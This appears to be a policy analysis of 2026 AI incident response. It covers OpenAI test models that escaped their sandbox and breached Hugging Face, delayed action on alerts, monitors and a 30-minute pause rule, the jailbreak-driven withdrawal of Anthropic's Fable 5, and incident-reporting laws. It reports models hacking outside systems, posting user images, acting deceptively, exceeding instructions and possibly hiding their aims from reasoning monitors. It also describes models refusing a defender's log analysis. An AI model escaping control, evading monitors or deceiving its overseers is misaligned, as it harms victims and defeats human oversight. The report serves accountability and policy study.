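| Alert to the first tests stopped (19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 UTC) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

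OpenAI could stop the tests in an afternoon, but it took almost eight weeks to decide to do so. The delay came from detecting the problem and escalating the warning to people with the knowledge and authority to act.

The attack began 12 days after the alert on 27 June, but OpenAI took 22 days from that alert to stop the tests for good. If staff had acted on it as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have stopped the tests more than 11 days before the attack began.

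Stopping the tests in June would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had kept them off until it understood what the models were doing. OpenAI halted the tests in July but restarted them after two days, when it had fixed the weaknesses it had found but missed others. Waymo's return to the freeways went wrong in a similar way.

The staff on call in June deserve some sympathy. The test was supposed to make the models hack, so suspicious activity was to be expected and an alarm would have been hard to interpret. But stopping the test by mistake would have done little harm. It would have delayed some measurements without cutting off any customers, which is much less disruption than developers face when they withdraw a public model.

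The on-call staff investigated, as OpenAI's emergency plans intended, but they seem to have lacked a rule telling them to stop when unsure.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, on a Saturday in June and two Sundays in July. That may be a coincidence, and weekend staffing may have made no difference. But automated tests run through the weekend, so a developer needs people available then who have the authority to stop them.

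### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses an AI model to separate real threats from everyday noise. It closed the route the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The date Hugging Face detected the attack is slightly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on about 11 July, the day the models first got into its production systems. But on Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests the 13th or later. On either date, it detected the attack at least six days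 before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests.

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. A person reading one a minute would need about seven working weeks. The company used AI models instead and finished in hours, although the first ones it tried, Anthropic's Fable and Opus models, refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker.

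Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model made by Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also meant it didn't have to send the attack data, or the credentials in it, to another company. It advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an emergency, but it does not regard the refusals as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

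In this case, the safeguards shut out a company under attack. A developer can make that less likely by giving trusted defenders wider access, but it has to approve them in advance. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its programme for such defenders by 21 July, about a week after the attack ended.

The episode also complicates the case against open-weight models, because developers' inability to recall them from attackers also keeps them available to defenders. It is unclear how much this helped Hugging Face, since the time it lost to the refusals is unknown and it might have found another way to read the log.

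### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked the hacking test altogether on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of experimental models that had done most of the damage and locking away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because few people used it. Complete containment therefore took ten days from the alert, even though every copy was inside the company.

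OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, the firm behind the 2024 outage, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour independently. It also paused some training, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, and the largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company said the work had come at significant cost and had delayed its research.

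Anthropic had a similar problem when some of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. It paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened their isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In February, Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier voluntary commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

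### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most important change for response times is a new rule about alerts. Its monitors now check models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception or attempts to get round security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

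If everyone follows the rule, a serious problem should lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The rule also shifts the burden of proof, as California's order to Waymo did. On 27 June, staff asked whether the activity was bad enough to justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would ask whether they could show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the activity was real. But the rule would have applied in June only if someone had rated the alert as severe, so its effect depends heavily on how OpenAI defines "severe".

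People still have to carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. That would shorten the decision stage to almost nothing but cause more mistaken stops.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In its review, the company made the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so they should do well on it, but the next incident may look different. An early alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they did not stop the test after the real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the models got into Hugging Face's production systems.

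The monitors have another weakness, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what the model is trying to do. Fortune noted that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had found examples of this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their aims.

### More breaches in September

On 3 September, eight days after publishing its technical report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the model's development in August because of these abilities, and it strengthened safeguards before release.

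Later that month, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed more incidents, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. They had also tried to break into other sites, including some US government sites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had not reviewed its models' past behaviour as quickly as it would have liked. In the week before 28 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time and promised to resume only when it had more safeguards.

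Mills's sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an evaluator would consider a problem. That number includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will find thousands of such cases even if its models misbehave in only 1% of them.

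Those volumes still make a fast response difficult. Suppose a developer receives 30,000 alerts over three months, about 330 a day, and staff spend 30 minutes on each. That would take 165 hours a day, the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, some of them at night. This is presumably one reason OpenAI reserves its strictest rule for the most severe alerts. But a serious problem could first appear as a minor alert, as may have happened in June.

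On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. No customers relied on the model yet, so OpenAI avoided the protests it faced when it removed GPT-4o.

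### Letters and subpoenas

| Date in 2026 | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI stops the tests and admits its role | |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training the main model involved | |
| 31 July | | House members send a letter |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra and informs the White House | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | |
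| Week of 24 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | Alabama's attorney general sends a subpoena |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI pauses training again | |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Mid-October | | The Federal Trade Commission confirms its subpoenas |

The House letter came ten days after OpenAI's admission, and Alabama's subpoena came about five weeks after the admission. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission opened a consumer protection inquiry over the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

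These steps were attempts to establish what had happened and who was responsible. They could not have contained the breach, which was over before the first of them. Five weeks is quick for a subpoena in a new kind of case, and about as long as OpenAI's own investigation, which took 36 days from the admission to the technical report. That investigation is a fairer comparison for the states' pace than the hours OpenAI took to stop a test.

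Some officials may have known of the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and Reuters reported that the company had gone to the FBI. The bureau declined to comment when Forlini asked. Even so, an investigator with only Hugging Face's evidence would have had to trace the attack to a private test at another company. OpenAI and Hugging Face made that connection by comparing credentials.

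Officials also relied on OpenAI for information about its later decisions. The company voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, and the federal review of new models was also voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The law on who is to blame is unsettled. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is generally a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and that OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face. If OpenAI's models can break into a company without anyone at OpenAI committing a crime, the threat of prosecution gives OpenAI little reason to watch its tests more closely. Consumer protection cases and lawsuits by victims might give it a stronger reason, but they take much longer than a breach.

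Pressure from inside the industry came sooner. Within three days of the admission, AI executives demanded to know how the breach had happened (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). On 25 July Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face could press its case so quickly because it had traced the intrusion itself and published what it knew, whereas a smaller victim might not have noticed the attack.

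### Did OpenAI correct itself?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI found a serious fault and fixed it at its own expense. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes, twice paused training it needed to compete, and gave up a planned launch. It also discovered its link to the breach through its own investigation, so it might have admitted the link even if Hugging Face had said nothing.

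Critics say OpenAI ignored repeated warnings until it had harmed someone else. Tom's Hardware reported that Jake Williams, a security industry veteran, called the escape a control failure. OpenAI largely concedes the criticism about the warnings. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

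The critics are right about the period up to 19 July. OpenAI had three chances to prevent the breach, and it understood what its models had done only after the harm to Hugging Face was over. The favourable reading fits the following weeks better, but the September disclosures make that reading harder to assess. Mills says only that the tens of thousands of incidents happened in recent months. If most of them happened before August, OpenAI and Anthropic had been missing a lot. If many happened later, the new safeguards were not working well.

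The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI had learned something, because the company acted on its researchers' concerns before the public could use the model. But it was under heavy pressure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the caution was its own. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news before the company confirmed it, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

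Withholding a model is also easier than stopping a test that is already running. A launch has a date and needs someone's approval, so people consider doubts beforehand. On 27 June, the test would continue unless someone on duty that Saturday decided to stop it. The 30-minute rule is meant to reverse that default, and the response to the next ambiguous alert will be better evidence of whether it works than any launch decision.

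The breach supports the weak claim that companies usually contain an incident first, although in this case the company was the victim. It counts against the strong claim that a developer's speed makes up for a slow government, because OpenAI's ability to stop its models did not help Hugging Face during the attack. A faster government would not have helped either without information that only OpenAI had. Even a law requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour might have failed, because the staff who investigated the June alert did not think it was serious enough to stop a test.

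## What happened when the US government ordered a model withdrawn?

A month before the Hugging Face breach, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about a day after officials heard of a way to jailbreak one of them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to trusted defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software.

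On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

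### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to tests at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those from Anthropic's rivals.

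Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. A Politico source cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
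| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
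| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute deadline came with the phone call. It had expired almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the letter took effect immediately.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Anthropic's source said the demand came suddenly and without details of the threat. Thezvi's blog post *The Once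 And Future Fable #2* adds that the White House waited overnight after Amazon's call before trying to reach Amodei. If so, Amodei was absent from the talks for much of those 24 hours. On either account, Anthropic kept the models online until the order came.

The makers of ordinary software usually get much longer than 90 minutes. Project Zero gives them seven days to patch a flaw even when attackers are already using it. Nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the models. That was possible because Anthropic controlled the servers, whereas Log4j's maintainers had no way to withdraw their software.

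### Who found, decided, switched off and restored

CrowdStrike noticed that its own update was faulty, decided to withdraw it and did so. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these tasks were split between organisations.

| Task | Who did it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Find the jailbreak | Amazon's researchers | Two days at most from release |
| Decide to withdraw the models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction | About a day from Amazon's call |
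| Switch them off | Anthropic | Under five hours from the letter |
| Decide when to restore them | Commerce, with other agencies | 14 days for limited use of Mythos 5, 18 days to lift all controls |

Fable 5 stayed offline nearly 100 times as long as Anthropic took to switch it off after receiving the letter, partly because more people had to approve the restart than the shutdown. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had needed no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). Several agencies were involved in the restart. According to one US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. After Anthropic made more changes, the heads of various agencies approved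 the restart one by one.

Nobody had settled in advance who would approve a restart or what the company would have to show. Six days after the order, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick with those questions. They also asked for the evidence behind the order and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### An export ban on a model that never left the country

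The order was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered every foreign national in the world. It could apply to those in the United States because export law has a "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as sending it to that person's home country.

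Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions in the letter. One covers exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

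The legal dispute is mainly about whether a person who sends a question to a hosted model and gets an answer has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things Commerce might be controlling:

- The model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign staff who work with them.
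- Some answers might count as technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. That would justify a ban on all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not hold such answers back.
- Use of the model in general is the most doubtful basis, because export controls have not traditionally covered software that people use remotely. The House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

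The *Harvard Law Review* essay also finds the government's case weak. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival might distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that if that risk doesn't make something an export, the risk of distillation shouldn't either.

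Officials also seem to have wanted the models withdrawn entirely, and to have used the export rules to ban foreign users because that was the power they had. When Amodei realised that the letter would take the models offline altogether, he phoned Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios. An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June set up voluntary testing of new models but gave the government no power to stop a release.

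A court might have found the order unlawful, but it took effect before any court was likely to rule. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied the same evening. A software company sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Governments can therefore act very quickly on uncertain authority if the company obeys before a court reviews the order. This is useful in a real emergency, but it gives little protection against a mistaken or vindictive order.

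### What changed while the models were offline

Anthropic's main technical change was a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reported that security experts had expected such a fix to take weeks, so the delay was not all bureaucracy. It is not known how much of the 18 days was spent on engineering and how much on waiting for approval.

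The new filter also blocks more harmless requests, especially during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users were complaining within days of Fable 5's return. Nobody has shown whether the filter contributed to the refusals Hugging Face encountered later in July, when an Opus model also refused.

It is hard to tell how much safer the changes made the model. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The US official says that CAISI rejected the company's first fixes. Both accounts could be true if the old safeguards were good overall but still let this technique through. But each account comes from a party to the dispute and makes that party look reasonable.

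Commerce first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Its letter of 26 June let a named list of organisations use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). This makes sense if the main worry was unknown users, but it also suggests that Commerce could have exempted trusted American organisations from the start and spared them two weeks without the model.

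Withdrawing a model briefly can be right even if keeping it offline for longer is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving a model online would cost society $100 million a day if its flaw is serious and nothing if the flaw is minor, while withdrawing it costs $20 million a day. If officials think there is a 30% chance that the flaw is serious, each day offline has an expected net benefit of $10 million. If two days of tests then reduce that chance to 5%, each further day offline has an expected net cost of $15 million, and another 17 days would cost $255 million. A government that can stop a model within hours should therefore also be able to review its decision within days. Lutnick's first letter set no end date and applied "until further notice".

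### Was the flaw worth a shutdown?

The government's case for withdrawing Fable 5 is that only its filters kept the public from using its hacking ability. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. Once somebody had got past the filters, officials could not be sure on a Friday afternoon how much further an attacker might go. A withdrawal can be reversed, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may do lasting damage. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this argument persuasive and describes the order as stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later.

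Other parts of the government's case are harder to check. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Nolan noted that, according to Anthropic, the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own assessment of the risk, but the letter to Anthropic gave no technical details.

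Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and these models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set the filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests within that margin.

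Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had given Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS.

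The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic described what the jailbreak had obtained, while an administration official defended singling out the company by saying that no other model had reached Mythos's level of ability. The official's point is relevant only if the jailbreak, or one like it, could unlock that ability. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no jailbreak that could. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how serious this flaw was. It is much weaker evidence about whether somebody would soon have found a worse one, which Anthropic itself expected to happen eventually.

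The objection to restricting access by nationality is stronger than the objection to acting at all. Such a rule works poorly for a hosted model because users sign up with an email address and can disguise their location, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. An American could also legally ask Fable 5 a question and forward the answer abroad. The order shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped with the fix, and it cut off Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that allies had lost the model just when they were supposed to be using it for defence.

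The order's critics also doubted the government's motives. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic was challenging in court. The administration said the order had nothing to do with that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial less convincing by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism.

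Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on 12 June, but by the end of the month it had promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure.

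A shared severity scale might have settled much of the June argument sooner. But Anthropic promises immediate action on the most severe jailbreaks only "upon confirmation of severity", and the two sides disagreed about severity. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

### How fast a government can be with one company to order

The Fable case shows that a government can act quickly against a dangerous technology when it already has the legal power. Commerce took about a day because Congress had given it a broad power eight years earlier. Similarly, California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways within days in November 2026 because the company operated under state permits. US officials had also already been considering an order like the one against Fable. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release,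 according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. It was worried about the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

The speed also depended on private companies. Amazon supplied the warning, and Anthropic carried out the order. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Either the testers missed what Amazon found within two days, or they saw it and did not consider it dangerous. The government decided quickly, but it has not shown that it could have detected the problem quickly on its own.

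A single letter was enough to withdraw Fable 5 because the public could reach the model only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A similar order from CISA after Log4Shell would have required thousands of organisations to comply. The letter also took effect worldwide, whereas Indonesia's block on Grok stopped the service only inside Indonesia. Only the United States had this power over Anthropic. Politicians in France and Britain complained about depending on services that another government could switch off, and their own governments had no equivalent way to switch Fable 5 back on.

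The order could not restrict other models with the same ability. Sy and Hudgins noted that some of the models Anthropic cited were open source, so no government could have recalled them. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted the help Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 could have got it from another model that same evening. In that case, the order could delay attackers only by keeping them from stronger abilities that the jailbreak had not unlocked.

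The case can't show whether fast government action prevented any harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no harm from any jailbreak of Fable 5, so supporters of the order can argue that it came in time, and critics that there was nothing to prevent.

The order may have a larger effect on how companies behave next time. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that when Commerce lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its promises. By then, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it could lose revenue and customers because of government action (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt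 revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). A developer in Anthropic's position might now withdraw a model voluntarily within the 90 minutes, which would look like another example of a company acting faster than a government.

Fear of an order could also make companies less willing to give warnings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Cloud companies that sell access to those models might also hesitate to report a jailbreak to officials, because doing so could leave their own customers without the model for weeks. An engineer at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that Amazon had "snitched".

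## What do reporting deadlines and emergency powers add?

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon told officials of the jailbreak, using a power that Congress had granted years earlier. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face a month later, officials had no such warning. OpenAI's responders had known since 5 July that models in a test had taken over an internal system, but no American law required the company to tell anyone.

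To back up a company, a government needs to know which model is causing trouble, where it is running, whether the company has stopped it and who else is in danger. It also needs the authority to warn possible victims and to order a pause if the company hesitates. Reporting laws can provide some of this information but not the authority, and the main American proposals to create that authority were still pending in Congress in December 2026.

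### Three sets of reporting rules

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026). The report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Developers must also send the office assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

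New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies that follow it must report much more than California requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a report covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

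| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
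| What starts the clock | Discovery | Identifying the incident | Learning that the model was involved |
| Internal testing | Internal use counts, but not safety evaluations like OpenAI's | Internal use counts, but the law would have missed the Hugging Face breach | Not clearly excluded, but unsettled for unreleased models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

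The American fines are small for companies of this size. Under one bill in Congress, the strictest duties would apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $9 million a day. At that rate, a company spends as much as California's largest fine in under three hours. The European fine increases with the company's size, so it is more likely to affect a decision.

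### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law didn't cover the breach because the breach did not kill or injure anybody or cause a catastrophe, and because the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mills reported that state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

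Europe's rules might have covered the attack. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general release on 9 July, the day the attack began, so OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the duty did not yet apply. It is less clear whether the duty applied to the other model, which was unreleased.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but it disclosed the breach voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California did not require any of the three companies to do so. Other developers may have had escapes and not disclosed them, and neither the state nor the federal government has the records to find out.

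In August OpenAI, which had once fought SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so it might not put OpenAI at much of a disadvantage. It would still be an improvement, because a deadline for reporting the problems a company notices is much more useful if the company also has to look for them.

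### The same breach on four clocks

If all these rules had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's reporting deadlines would have depended on which event they were counted from.

| Deadline | From the first alert, 27 June | From opening an incident, 5 July | From finding its own role, 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | 28 June | 6 July | 21 July |
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 8 July | 23 July |
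| 5 days (EU code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 2 July | 10 July | 25 July |
| 15 days (California, other incidents) | 12 July | 20 July | 4 August |

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The last column is closest to the legal rules because it counts from 20 July, when OpenAI first learned that its models had broken into another company. Every date in it falls at least eight days after the attack ended. Even the 24-hour limit would not have required a report before 21 July, when OpenAI told the public anyway.

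Shortening the reporting deadline doesn't help much when detection is slow. About 55 days passed between the first signs in late May and OpenAI's discovery of its role. With a 15-day limit, officials could have waited about 70 days from those first signs. A 24-hour limit would have cut that to about 56 days, a reduction of only a fifth.

An earlier trigger would have helped more. If opening an internal incident had started the clock on 5 July, California's 24-hour limit and New York's 72-hour limit would both have expired before the models attacked Hugging Face. A report on 6 July could not have mentioned the attack, but an official who read it that day could have asked why OpenAI was about to resume the test on 7 July and whether anyone had checked that the models could no longer reach the internet.

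Counting the reporting deadline from 27 June would be harder to arrange, because the alert itself would have to trigger the report. CISA's 2026 directive works that way for federal agencies, but AI developers don't send any government a comparable automatic feed.

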